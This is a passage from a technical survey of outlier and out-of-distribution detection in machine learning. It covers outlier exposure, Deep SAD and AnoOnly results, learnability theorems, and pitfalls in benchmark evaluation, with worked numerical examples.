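Someone without a suitable collection of outliers can generate them. Steinwart and colleagues drew artificial points uniformly, but in high dimensions almost none of these land near the normal data. Placing the points near the edge of the normal data avoids this problem, but relies on a tight boundary around the normal data also excluding everything farther away.

One way to make such outliers is to damage normal images. Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to images and used the results for outlier exposure, but the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new outliers. Ren and colleagues' classifier similarly learned to tell clothing from damaged clothing but then failed on digits.

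Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. They trained the first network to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary, and trained the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on those images. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this method with the same settings for all outliers, whereas Lee and colleagues had tuned it separately for each test set. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC rose only from 0.881 to 0.896, and the false alarm rate at the threshold for catching 95% of outliers rose from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the same network on real web pictures raised the AUROC to 0.972 and reduced the false alarm rate to 11.8%.

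Closeness to the normal data still helps when the example outliers are real. In the text experiments, detection improved significantly when the team processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the normal data, because otherwise the network could separate the two sources by superficial cues. But when the team gave more weight to the most difficult example images, detection of the hardest outliers improved while detection of plain noise became slightly worse, so a detector apparently needs examples both near to and far from the normal data.

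### Pushing outliers away from a centre

Another group of methods builds on Deep SVDD and the central point to which it maps normal data. *Deep SAD*, which Ruff and others introduced in 2020, adds a term for known outliers. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AnoOnly*, give its loss, which apart from a penalty on large weights is

Σ d(x)² over normal data + Σ 1/d(x)² over known outliers,

where d(x) is the distance between the network's output for x and the centre. Moving an outlier from a distance of 0.5 to a distance of 2 reduces its loss from 4 to 0.25. Moving it on to 10 saves only another 0.24, so training concentrates on outliers that are still close to the centre.

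Deep SAD lets outliers lie anywhere far from the centre, whereas a "none of these" class gives them a separate output. But the network still learns from its example outliers which features should move an input away from the centre, and nothing in the loss makes it push away an outlier with different features.

*Hypersphere classification* is a similar method that turns the distance from the centre into a probability that the input is an outlier. The probability is zero at the centre and approaches one as the distance grows. *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) compared the method with an ordinary two-class classifier, using one CIFAR-10 class at a time as normal data and CIFAR-100 photographs as training outliers. The average AUROC was 0.959 for hypersphere classification, 0.960 for the ordinary classifier and 0.554 for Deep SVDD, which was trained without outliers.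 On this task, training with example outliers mattered far more than which loss was used.

### Which methods estimate the same ratio

In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) worked out the score each method would produce with unlimited data and a perfect fit. Let n(x) be the probability that an input x is normal rather than a training outlier. A two-class classifier learns n(x) directly. In a classifier with an extra class for outliers, n(x) is one minus the probability of that class. *Energy-based detection* trains a quantity computed from all the classifier's outputs to be low on normal data and high on outliers, and its ideal score is an increasing function of n(x).

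These three methods therefore rank inputs in the same order, by the likelihood ratio between the training outliers and the normal data. The ratio of two density models gives the same ranking if one describes the normal data and the other describes the same outliers. Scoring inputs by the density of the normal data alone is the special case where the training outliers are uniform noise.

Outlier exposure produces a different score. Among training examples at x, a share n(x) is normal and has class labels with probabilities p(c | x). Training treats the rest as if they belonged to every class equally. The best prediction is the average of the two:

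f_c(x) = n(x) p(c | x) + (1 − n(x))/K.

If m(x) is the highest of the probabilities p(c | x), the highest predicted probability is

n(x) [m(x) − 1/K] + 1/K.

An input therefore counts as normal only if it both looks unlike the training outliers and clearly belongs to one class. Suppose there are ten classes. A blurred image of an animal has a 90% chance of being normal but could equally be a cat or a dog, so m = 0.5 and the score is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.46. Another image has only a 60% chance of being normal, but if it is normal, it is almost certainly a truck, so m = 0.95 and the score is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.1 = 0.61. Outlier exposure ranks the animal image as more unusual, although the truck image is more likely to be an outlier.

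This is a mistake if future outliers come from the same source as the examples. If they don't, n(x) is less reliable, and the classifier's uncertainty adds information that depends less on the choice of examples. An extra-class network can also use this information if the detector's score is the highest probability among the *normal* classes.

Bitterwolf and colleagues then trained networks with the same architecture, using OpenImages, a large photo collection, as the example outliers. The table shows FPR@95, the share of outliers accepted as normal, so lower is better. The first three result columns use CIFAR-10 as normal data, and the last uses CIFAR-100.

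| Method | House numbers | Celebrity portraits | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without outliers | 47.9% | 76.0% | 60.4% | 80.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 9.6% | 0.5% | 54.1% | 84.6% |
| Extra class | 2.4% | 1.0% | 72.0% | 93.9% |
| Extra class, highest normal class | 7.5% | 6.3% | 55.2% | 84.5% |
| Energy | 10.4% | 0.2% | 65.6% | 92.8% |
| Separate two-class classifier | 6.2% | 8.7% | 83.8% | 96.5% |

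(Portraits are missing from the tests with CIFAR-100 as normal data because that dataset has classes for men and women.)

On these small images, the network with the extra class was as accurate on CIFAR-10 as the classifier without it, at 95.2%, so complexity was not an obstacle. All the methods also did well on far outliers, but on near outliers the best of them improved only slightly on the classifier that had seen no outliers, and several did worse. With CIFAR-100 as normal data, the separate classifier accepted 96.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs as normal, which is no better than guessing.

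The same type of two-class classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with OpenImages photographs as outliers, rejected almost all new OpenImages photographs, but this helped little in detecting CIFAR-100 images. One possible reason is that the two CIFAR sets share incidental properties, such as the way their photographs were shrunk, that OpenImages photographs lack.

The three scores that use class information did best on near outliers, as the analysis suggests. Bitterwolf and colleagues found little difference between the methods on average, but they recommend scoring by the highest normal class when nothing is known about future outliers.

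### How few images can be enough

A training set of outliers can be small. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020), Ruff and others reported that a classifier trained with 64 random natural images as outliers beat the best earlier detectors on a test built from ImageNet classes. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) showed that even a single outlier image could give a decent detector if the researchers chose it well.

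These findings seem to contradict the argument that outliers are too diverse to sample. By that argument, 64 pictures could represent only a tiny part of everything that is not, say, an aeroplane. But a classifier only has to find features that aeroplanes share and other pictures lack, not model every other kind of picture. A few contrasting examples may be enough to identify those features.

Training on example outliers may work especially well for natural images. Ruff and others attribute their result to the structure of images at several scales, which they found makes each example unusually informative. A photograph of a dog differs from one of an aeroplane in its fine texture, shapes and overall layout, and many other photographs differ from aeroplanes in similar ways.

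The tests are also favourable to outlier exposure because their outliers are mostly ordinary photographs of other objects, and anyone can download millions of those. No similar collection exists for future defects in a casting, and a picture of a dog shows little about what a hairline crack would look like. Liznerski and colleagues note that outlier exposure can fail to represent the relevant anomalies, especially when the normal data are not natural images.

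However, the examples don't always have to match the outliers closely. In the same team's tests on traffic signs, some types of sign were treated as normal and the others as outliers. A classifier trained with CIFAR-100 photographs as outliers, none of them traffic signs, had an average AUROC of 0.943, compared with 0.582 for Deep SVDD. But the signs, like the CIFAR-100 images, are photographs of objects, so the result is weak evidence about detecting fine surface defects.

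### When one known kind hides another

In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) tested what happens when the known outliers are all of one kind. They treated one class as normal, trained a detector with a second class as outliers, and tested it on each remaining class separately. They compared the detector's recall, the share of outliers it caught at a fixed false alarm rate, with that of a similar detector trained on normal data alone. The tests covered pictures of clothing, satellite measurements and recordings of radio signals, and used several pairs of detectors, including Deep SAD and Deep SVDD.

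In the first scenario, the training outliers resembled the normal data. With tops as normal data and shirts as outliers, Deep SAD caught many more pullovers than Deep SVDD. For classes unlike shirts, such as boots, its recall was about the same or significantly lower. The changes were more extreme on the radio data, where training on one type of misuse raised recall on that type and a similar one from almost zero to more than 93%, but lowered recall on two other types by more than 50%.

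In the second scenario, the training outliers looked very different from the normal data. When Ye and colleagues used trainers instead of shirts as the training outliers, recall rose to at least 80% for trainers, sandals, boots and bags, and changed little for other clothes. On the radio data, training on a dissimilar type of outlier changed little.

In the third scenario, the training outliers were a mix of shirts and trainers, in three different proportions. Detection of most other classes improved, but recall on trousers fell in all three cases. Trousers were relatively unlike both shirts and trainers, so adding a second kind of training outlier did not help the detector find them.

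Ye and colleagues think that outliers close to the normal data force larger changes in the score, which affect other outliers unevenly. The earlier Gaussian example shows how this can reduce recall. If a detector switches from the density rule to the exact likelihood ratio for outliers from N(2, 1), its recall on them rises from 52% to 64%. Because the number of false alarms is fixed, the detector can only flag more on the right by flagging less on the left, and here it stops flagging anything on the left. Its recall on outliers from N(−2, 1) therefore falls from 52% to about 0.01%.

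Ye and colleagues also calculated how many examples are needed to measure such a change in recall. The number grows with 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error, so halving the error requires four times as many examples. But the calculation assumes that the test outliers are representative of those the detector will encounter, so it can't be used to detect a loss of recall on kinds of outlier that nobody has collected.

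### Learning the wrong difference

A detector can also learn a property of the examples that has nothing to do with why they are outliers. Liznerski and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits in seven colours. Red digits and the digit one in any colour were normal, and all other digits, such as a green seven, were outliers.

A classifier trained with coloured letters as outliers had an AUROC of 0.98. Another classifier, trained on real outliers from the task but only on the blue digits, had an AUROC of 0.75. Although only the blue digits were examples of what the detector had to find, the letters varied in both colour and shape.

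To see what the classifiers had learned, Liznerski and colleagues trained a generator to alter outliers until a classifier classed them as normal. For the classifier trained on letters, the generator turned outliers red or changed them into ones, which are the two correct ways to make them normal. For the classifier trained on blue digits, the altered versions of a cyan five and a yellow eight did not look normal. They conclude that this classifier had learned to treat blue as anomalous and did not generalise to other colours.

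Li and colleagues found a similar limit with a "none of these" class. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. When they tested it on the other classes of CIFAR-100, the network put bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, in the extra class. It often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the normal classes.

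This experiment used only two classes of example outliers, so it doesn't contradict the good results with varied web pictures. But it shows that labelling a class "none of these" is not enough to make a network assign everything else to it. Li and colleagues consider the extra class the most natural remedy in principle, but they think representative examples are often unavailable. In autonomous driving, for instance, each new outlier may be different.

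### The cost for familiar objects in new conditions

Training on outliers can also affect the classifier's main task. Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with outlier exposure, using TIN-597, a collection of small pictures, as the outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most test sets with new classes, but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from photographs.

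They then tested how well the networks classified familiar objects under covariate shift. The test images were photographs from two other collections and CIFAR-10 photographs altered with noise, blur, fog and similar effects. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these images by more than 10 percentage points.

Li and colleagues attribute the loss to training the network to be uncertain over a large and varied set of images. The choice of outliers may have made it worse. TIN-597 contains pictures from ImageNet, as do the two other photo collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10, so the network may have learned to be unsure about pictures of that type. That overlap would not explain the loss on the altered CIFAR-10 photographs.

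Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs also fell significantly. This loss is not inevitable, since Bitterwolf and colleagues measured 95.1% accuracy with outlier exposure and 95.2% without it. But they did not test familiar objects under new conditions, and a team that checks only ordinary test accuracy could miss the larger loss there.

### Detecting kinds missing from training

Some methods aim to use known outliers without fitting them too closely. Zhou and colleagues argue that in Deep SAD the many normal examples outweigh the few outliers. Their method, AnoOnly, keeps only the loss on outliers. The normal data still pass through a *batch normalization* layer, which shifts and rescales each feature to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the batch. Since nearly every example in a batch is normal, this keeps normal data near a common centre while the loss pushes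 the outliers away.

To test the detector on kinds of outlier it had not seen, the researchers treated one CIFAR-10 class as normal and the other nine as outliers, then labelled outliers from only one, three or five of those nine classes. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Kinds of outlier in training | Deep SAD, seen kinds | Deep SAD, unseen kinds | AnoOnly, seen kinds | AnoOnly, unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
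| 1 | 0.722 | 0.688 | 0.934 | 0.717 |
| 3 | 0.669 | 0.654 | 0.835 | 0.789 |
| 5 | 0.651 | 0.635 | 0.826 | 0.799 |

When AnoOnly was trained on one kind of outlier, it scored 0.217 lower on unseen kinds than on the known one. The gap shrank to 0.027 when it was trained on five kinds. Part of the change could come from which classes remained for testing, but the result fits the other evidence that training on more varied outliers helps.

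Much of AnoOnly's advantage also seems to come from giving the outliers more weight. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the labelled outliers more often in training, Deep SAD trained on five kinds of outlier reached 0.776 on unseen kinds. All these detectors used features from a pretrained network that had probably been trained on similar objects, so the features may already have captured the kinds left out of the detector's training.

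Recent work on harmful prompts, described in the previous section, also suggests that detectors depend on the variety of their training examples. Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on many collections, and they performed better on new collections than the classifiers Wang and colleagues (2025) trained on a single collection of harmful prompts, although the two studies used different measures.

### When to use example outliers

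Example outliers help most when future outliers will come from the same source, as with a machine that keeps failing in the same few ways. They can also help detect new kinds of outliers if the examples are varied enough that no incidental property, such as colour or image processing, separates them from the normal data. Examples are riskiest when they are all of one kind and closely resemble the normal data. Outlier exposure is also risky for a classifier that has to recognise familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions.

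A team with several known kinds of outlier can leave each kind out of training in turn and measure the detector's recall on it. If recall is lower than that of a detector trained only on normal data, training on the other kinds has made the detector worse at finding new kinds of outlier. Holding back some examples of every kind is a weaker test because it measures only how well the detector recognises kinds it was trained on.

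A team can also reserve some of the allowed false alarms for unknown outliers. In the Gaussian example, suppose the known outliers come from N(2, 1) and the detector may flag 5% of normal data. If it flags 4% on the right and 1% on the left, instead of all 5% on the right, recall on the known outliers falls only from 64% to 60%, while recall on outliers from N(−2, 1) rises from almost zero to 37%. This split is best if about three quarters of future outliers come from N(2, 1) and the rest from N(−2, 1). A team that expects a larger fraction to be of new kinds should reserve more of the false alarms for them.

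## What can be learned from normal data alone

A detector that misses outliers may need more normal data, or its task may be one that no amount of normal data can solve. Learning theory distinguishes the two situations by whether the problem is *learnable*, meaning that a single procedure, given enough data, comes close to the best available answer in every case the problem allows.

In outlier detection, a case is a pair of distributions, one for normal data and one for outliers, and the procedure sees examples only from the first. The best available answer is the detector that someone who knew both distributions would pick from a chosen family, such as all neural networks of a certain design. If AUROC is the measure of quality, the problem is learnable when every allowed case satisfies

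best AUROC in the family − average AUROC of the learned score ≤ ε(n),

where the average is over samples of n normal examples and ε(n) falls to zero as n grows.

What can be learned from normal data alone depends on which normal and outlier distributions the problem allows. If normal data always come from N(0, 1) and outliers always come from N(2, 1), the problem is trivially learnable, because a procedure can ignore the training data and rank larger values as more unusual.

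### One set of normal data, two possible sources of outliers

In a second case, the normal data still come from N(0, 1) but the outliers come from N(−2, 1). As shown earlier, the best ranking for each case has an AUROC of 0.921, but no single score can average more than 0.855 over the two. This is because a score's average AUROC over the two cases equals its AUROC against an equal mixture of the two kinds of outlier, which can be at most 0.855.

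A procedure that learns only from normal data receives the same data in both cases, so this limit applies to any score it produces, even if the procedure makes random choices. Averaged over the two cases, the score falls at least 0.921 − 0.855 = 0.066 short of the best ranking, however much normal data the procedure is given.

The shortfall also depends on the family of scores. If every score in the family gives x and −x the same value, the best available AUROC is 0.855 in both cases. The density score achieves this, so the problem becomes learnable. No outlier has become easier to detect, so a problem can be learnable and still have poor detectors.

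### When normal data and outliers overlap

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this argument in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. The problem is learnable only if, for any two outlier distributions that can accompany the same normal data, the best AUROC against a mixture of them equals the weighted average of the best AUROCs against each. The example fails this condition because the best AUROC against the mixture is 0.855, while the weighted average is 0.921. They conclude that if normal data and outliers can have any distributions, the problem is not learnable for any family of scores in which two scores rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders.

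That result applies to a detector that must handle every possible outlier, including outliers concentrated where normal data are densest. A factory that can rule out some of these outliers may have a learnable problem. The result also does not show how large the shortfall would be in a particular case.

Fang and colleagues also study detectors that assign each input to a known class or label it an outlier, and judge them by their error rate. The best threshold for such a detector depends on the share of outliers among future inputs. With outliers from N(2, 1), the detector with the fewest errors flags readings above 1 if half of all inputs are outliers, and above 3.3 if 1% are. Using the higher threshold when half are outliers raises the error rate from 16% to 45%, and using the lower one when 1% are outliers raises it from 1% to 16%. Normal data contain no information about the share, so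 this problem is not learnable even when the outlier distribution is known.

They prove that, for a single class of normal data and standard neural networks, any overlap between normal data and outliers rules out learnability by error rate when the share of outliers is unknown. But the overlap can be too small to matter. If normal data come from N(0, 1) and outliers from N(10, 1), a threshold at 5 misclassifies fewer than 3 in 10 million inputs, whatever the share of outliers. The problem still counts as unlearnable because the two distributions overlap and the excess error never reaches zero.

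### When they do not overlap

Suppose instead that no input could come from both sources, so that a perfect detector exists in principle. Learnability then depends on how flexible the family of detectors is. One measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the family can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. A finite VC dimension guarantees learnability in ordinary classification, but Fang and colleagues prove that it prevents learnability here when performance is measured by error rate, provided that the family can flag any given input and contains detectors that accept arbitrarily many inputs.

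A small example shows the problem with too little flexibility. Suppose half of all inputs are outliers and each detector can accept only one interval. Half of the normal readings lie between 0 and 1, and the other half lie between 2 and 3.

- If the outliers lie between 4 and 5, accepting everything from 0 to 3 makes no errors, while accepting only 0 to 1 is wrong on 25% of inputs.
- If the outliers lie between 1.2 and 1.8, accepting 0 to 3 is wrong on 50% of inputs, and the best detector, which accepts only 0 to 1, is wrong on 25%.

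The normal data are the same in both cases, and either choice is 25 percentage points worse than the best in one of them.

A detector that could accept two separate intervals would avoid this. More generally, Fang and colleagues prove that some fully connected network is flexible enough to make the problem learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. This holds whether performance is measured by error rate or AUROC.

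Digital images meet that condition. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images. But another of their theorems shows that learnability by AUROC fails once the number of possible inputs reaches (28d + 14) log(14d + 7), where d is the VC dimension of the comparisons that a family of scores can make between pairs of inputs. For images of this size, d would have to exceed roughly 10⁷³⁹², far more than any network anyone could build would provide.

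The amount of data required is just as unrealistic. If there are finitely many possible inputs, and normal and anomalous inputs don't overlap, a detector can work by memorizing the normal examples and flagging everything else. But it will raise false alarms until its training data includes nearly every normal image, which in the worst case takes about as many examples as there are possible images.

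The theorem does not rule out detecting house numbers among photographs. It concerns a detector that must succeed for every pair of non-overlapping distributions, including pairs where the outliers differ from normal photographs by one brightness step in one pixel.

### Restricting the possible outliers

Fang and colleagues also find more realistic conditions under which the problem is learnable. In one setting, normal data can come from only finitely many distributions, as when researchers work with a fixed set of datasets. The problem is then learnable by error rate if and only if each distribution has a single detector that is nearly the best both at accepting the normal data and at flagging every kind of outlier that can accompany it. Checking this requires a list of the possible outliers, which is usually unavailable.

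A second condition requires the equal mixture of normal data and outliers to have a density between 1/b and b throughout the input space, measured against a fixed reference. The problem is then learnable if a family of detectors with limited flexibility contains a perfect one for every case. If normal data and outliers do not overlap, outliers must fill all the space that normal data leave empty, and their density there can vary by a factor of at most b². This relaxes the assumption of uniform outliers that justifies a density threshold. Photographs of valve bodies with nails on them would violate the condition for any moderate b, because they occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images.

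Far outliers are easier to detect. If every outlier is more than some distance τ from all normal data, and all inputs lie in a closed, bounded region, a detector based on the nearest normal example succeeds given enough data. Fang and colleagues leave open whether near outliers can be detected from normal data alone.

### Letting the amount of data depend on the case

These definitions require one sample size to be enough for every allowed case. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call this *uniform* learnability. They compare it with *non-uniform* learnability, in which the number of normal examples needed may depend on the case. For example, if normal data form k widely separated clusters, a detector needs examples from nearly all of them, so the sample size it needs is finite for each k but grows without limit as k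 increases.

The table gives their results for the case where normal data and outliers do not overlap. The detector can take any form, so limited flexibility is no longer an obstacle.

| Further assumption | Procedure | Learnable if sample size may vary? | Learnable with one sample size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | No | No |
| Outliers are more than τ from normal data | Accept a ball of radius τ around each example | Yes | If the normal region has a known maximum width |
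| The outlier density is smooth | Accept smaller balls | Yes | Same condition |
| The normal density is smooth | Accept regions where the estimated density is high enough | Yes | Same condition |
| The normal region is convex | Accept the convex hull of the examples | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| The normal region is convex and the data have a density | Accept the convex hull | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

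"Smooth" here means Hölder continuous, so that the density f satisfies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C‖x − y‖^γ for known constants C and γ.

In the second row, a ball of radius τ around a normal example cannot contain an outlier, so the detector's only errors are false alarms. The procedure can measure the false alarm rate on fresh normal data and keep collecting examples until the rate is low enough.

The number of examples needed can still be enormous. If normal data fill a ball ten times as wide as the small balls used to cover it, the cover takes at least 10ᵈ small balls in d dimensions, or 10²⁰ in 20 dimensions. Real data usually occupy a much thinner region, which takes fewer examples to cover.

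The fourth row justifies density thresholds without assuming that outliers are uniformly distributed. If normal data and outliers do not overlap, the density of normal data is zero at every outlier. If that density is smooth, it is also close to zero nearby, so little normal data can lie there, and flagging low-density inputs causes few false alarms.

The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the examples. It fails when nearly all normal data lie on the edge of a disc, because new points on the edge fall outside the hull of earlier ones. This cannot happen if the normal data have a density, because the edge has no area and therefore no probability.

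The first row is a stronger negative result than Fang and colleagues proved, and its proof refutes one of their conjectures. Any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many outlier distributions. A detector that guards against all of them must flag almost everything it has not seen, including most new normal inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if a share α of inputs are outliers, no procedure can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α). With 10% outliers, this bound is 9%, while a detector that accepts everything has an error rate of 10%.

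They suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties like those in the table. This is plausible, but normal data cannot confirm it, because the procedures need τ or the smoothness constants in advance, and both the gap and the absence of overlap are facts about outliers.

### When the shape of the normal region is known

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related problem. The learner knows a family of regions that includes the true normal region, and outliers may lie anywhere outside that true region. The standard procedure looks at every region in the family that contains all the normal examples, and accepts an input only if it lies in all of them. The true region is one of these, so the procedure never accepts an outlier.

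If the family consists of upright rectangles, the procedure accepts the smallest rectangle around the examples, which soon covers nearly all the normal data. If the family consists of half-planes (everything on one side of a straight line), the procedure accepts the convex hull of the examples, and it fails again on data from the edge of a disc.

According to a theorem from the 1980s, a family of regions is learnable from normal data alone if and only if the set of all finite intersections of its regions has finite VC dimension. Upright rectangles meet this condition because their intersections are also upright rectangles, which have VC dimension 4. Half-planes fail it because they can intersect to form polygons with any number of sides, and the VC dimension of those polygons is infinite. If the learner also had labelled outliers, half-planes would be easy to learn, because their own VC dimension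 is 3.

The new results concern procedures that must return a region from the family itself. Ben-David and colleagues prove that such procedures can work only if the family has a finite VC dimension and meets a second condition. For any tolerance η, there must be a number M such that, whatever the examples, one can choose M regions from the family that all contain them, with any input that the examples do not force to be normal lying in at most a share η of these regions. The procedure then picks one of the M regions at random, and for some families no procedure without randomness works. They also find families with a finite VC dimension that remain unlearnable even if the sample size may depend on the case.

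### Unlabelled data that contain outliers

Suppose a team has clean normal data and a second, unlabelled set in which a share α of the inputs are outliers. If p is the density of normal data, a that of outliers and m that of the unlabelled set, then

m(x)/p(x) = (1 − α) + α · a(x)/p(x).

The left side increases with the likelihood ratio, so both rank inputs in the same order. In the Gaussian example, outliers from N(2, 1) would appear in the unlabelled set as an excess of high readings. With enough data, the team could approach the AUROC of 0.921 without labelling any outliers or knowing α.

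Choosing a threshold that catches a given share of outliers requires knowing α, the proportion of outliers in the unlabelled data, or at least an upper limit on it. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli et al., 2018) starts with any detector trained on clean data and compares its scores on the clean and unlabelled sets. Suppose 10% of the unlabelled inputs are outliers, and 90% of clean inputs but only 81.5% of unlabelled ones score below some value. Normal inputs account for 0.9 × 90 = 81 of those 81.5 percentage points. The other 0.5 points are outliers, or 5% of all outliers in the set. A threshold at that value therefore catches 95% of outliers and flags 10% of normal inputs.

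With finite samples, these percentages are estimates. Liu and colleagues prove that if each set has more than

½ · ln[2/(1 − √(1 − δ))] · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)²

inputs, the share of outliers missed exceeds the target by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = ε = 0.05, this means about 315,000 inputs per set if 10% of the unlabelled ones are outliers, and about 35 million if 1% are.

The formula's data requirement is very conservative. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs per set and 10% outliers, a target of 95% gave an average detection rate of 93.4%, with 1.7% false alarms. The formula would have required about 157,000 inputs to guarantee the detection rate that 95 of the 100 runs reached. Very small samples do lower the detection rate, however. It averaged 71% with 100 inputs per set and 1% outliers, which meant about one outlier in the unlabelled set.

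The guarantee covers missed outliers but not false alarms, so a poor detector can satisfy it by flagging almost everything. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022) reports tests with the same 95% target and 10% outliers. On handwritten digits, the method caught 93.6% of outliers and flagged 34.0% of normal images. On Tiny ImageNet, it caught 91.2% and flagged 63.8%. Overstating the share of outliers preserves the guarantee but increases false alarms. For the digits, using 10.8% instead of 10% raised the false alarm rate from 34.0% to 42.7%.

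An upper limit on the share of anomalies usually has to come from outside knowledge, such as an ecologist's estimate of how many insects in a net belong to new species. Liu and colleagues cite a proof by Blanchard and others (2010) that, without assumptions about the distributions, data of this type generally cannot provide a useful upper limit. In Liu and colleagues' tests, methods that estimate the share without a guarantee worked reasonably well when there was enough data.

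The guarantee also requires future outliers to come from the same distribution as those in the unlabelled set. It does not cover adversaries who invent new kinds of outlier, or the losses that Ye and colleagues measured when training outliers were unrepresentative.

### Rejecting inputs or whole test sets

Unlabelled test data can also help a classifier decide when to abstain. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of this task. In *PQ learning*, the classifier may reject individual inputs. It must accept nearly all inputs from the training distribution and rarely accept a test input that it misclassifies. In *TDS learning*, the classifier accepts or rejects the whole test set, and must accept if the training and test distributions are the same.

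Klivans and colleagues prove that any efficient method for judging whole test sets can be turned into an efficient method for judging individual inputs, which looks harder. When the original method rejects a test set, the difference it detected between training and test data gives a test for single inputs that is slightly better than guessing. Repeatedly dividing the input space into regions makes this test stronger.

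The obstacle in this setting is computing time. An efficient method that handled half-spaces under any training distribution would also solve what Klivans and colleagues describe as a long-standing open problem in learning theory. They avoid this by letting the method query labels for training inputs it selects before it receives the test set.

Both versions assume that every test input belongs to one of the known classes. They therefore apply to familiar objects in new conditions, but not to a species of insect outside those classes.

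## How outlier detectors are tested

The theorems in the previous section don't predict how well a particular detector will work on real photographs, so researchers test it experimentally. The usual test takes normal data from one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and outliers from another, such as SVHN. Researchers train a detector on CIFAR-10's training photographs, use it to score new CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN's house numbers, and report the AUROC or FPR@95. They usually repeat this with several outlier sets and average the results.

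The test is easy to run and reproduce, but in real use nobody chooses the outliers in advance. The results are too optimistic if the detector's builders used any knowledge of the test outliers.

### Where outlier information leaks in

A detector trained on example outliers has an unfair advantage if the test outliers belong to the same classes. The first version of OpenOOD, a benchmark that runs many detectors under common rules, allowed this overlap. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses different classes for training and test outliers, but the two sets can still share a source. Outlier exposure trains on TIN-597, whose pictures come from ImageNet, as do those in the test set Tiny ImageNet. With CIFAR-100 as normal data, outlier exposure raised the AUROC on near outliers, which include Tiny ImageNet, from 0.803 to 0.883. On far outliers its AUROC was 0.814, lower than that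 of several methods trained without outliers.

Many detectors also have settings, such as the number of neighbours to compare an image with. Zhang and colleagues name four papers from 2018 to 2021 whose authors used the test images to choose such settings.

If researchers set a detector's threshold to catch 95% of the outliers, information about the test outliers leaks into the threshold, which changes with each outlier set. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) object that anyone who deploys a detector has to choose one threshold for all inputs. Setting the threshold to accept 95% of normal data avoids the problem.

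Researchers can also try many detectors and report the one that did best on the test outliers. Suppose 20 detectors are equally good, and chance alone gives each measured AUROC a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 20 will then look about 0.019 better than it is.

Testers can also make a detector look worse than it is by leaving the outlier class in its normal data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a test on documents with this mistake. Retraining the detector without that class raised its AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. An audit of 24 standard pairs of datasets flagged only one, which was a hard pair anyway, so this mistake is probably rare in tests that use separate datasets.

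### The three-dataset test

Shafaei and colleagues designed a test in which a detector can be tuned on some outliers but is scored on different ones.

1. Train on normal data alone. For example, train a classifier to recognise the ten classes of CIFAR-10.
2. Take new normal images and one set of outliers, say handwritten digits, and find the rule that best separates the two.
3. Fix that rule and measure its accuracy on more normal images and a third dataset, say pictures of clothing, in equal numbers.
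4. Repeat this with other combinations of datasets and average the results.

Methods differ in how much they learn in the second step. A detector that flags images when the classifier's highest probability is low learns only a threshold then, whereas an ordinary two-class classifier does all its learning in this step.

The team compared this test with the usual one by running each method on 46 pairs of datasets and 308 triplets. The images had between 784 and 27,648 values each. A two-class classifier was almost perfect when the test outliers came from the dataset it had trained on, but its accuracy fell to 68% on a third dataset, where guessing gives 50%. In general, the methods with the most freedom in the second step lost the most accuracy.

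The best method was ODIN, which rescales a classifier's outputs and slightly alters the image before thresholding the highest probability. Its average accuracy on realistic high-dimensional images was below 80%. Using the distance to the nearest training image was competitive on small greyscale images but only slightly more accurate than guessing on larger ones.

PixelCNN++, the density model, did worse than guessing in some settings. An autoencoder, which compresses an image and flags it if the reconstruction is poor, beat it on every normal dataset. Shafaei and colleagues suspect that the model's likelihoods are unreliable far from its training data. The inverted likelihoods described earlier would also produce poor results, because flagging low-likelihood images fails at any threshold when outliers have higher likelihoods than normal images.

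Accuracy in this test depends on the threshold as well as the ranking. A detector could rank every outlier in the third dataset above every normal image and still score 50%, if the threshold chosen on the second dataset is too high to flag any of them. This makes the test harsher than AUROC but closer to actual use.

### The same idea with current networks

Those results describe detectors from 2018 and 2019, before the large pretrained networks now in use. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, ran a similar test on 11 public ImageNet networks and six types of network trained on CIFAR-100. They fitted each detector in two ways, first on half of an outlier dataset and then separately on all the other outlier datasets. They tested both versions on the remaining half of the first dataset.

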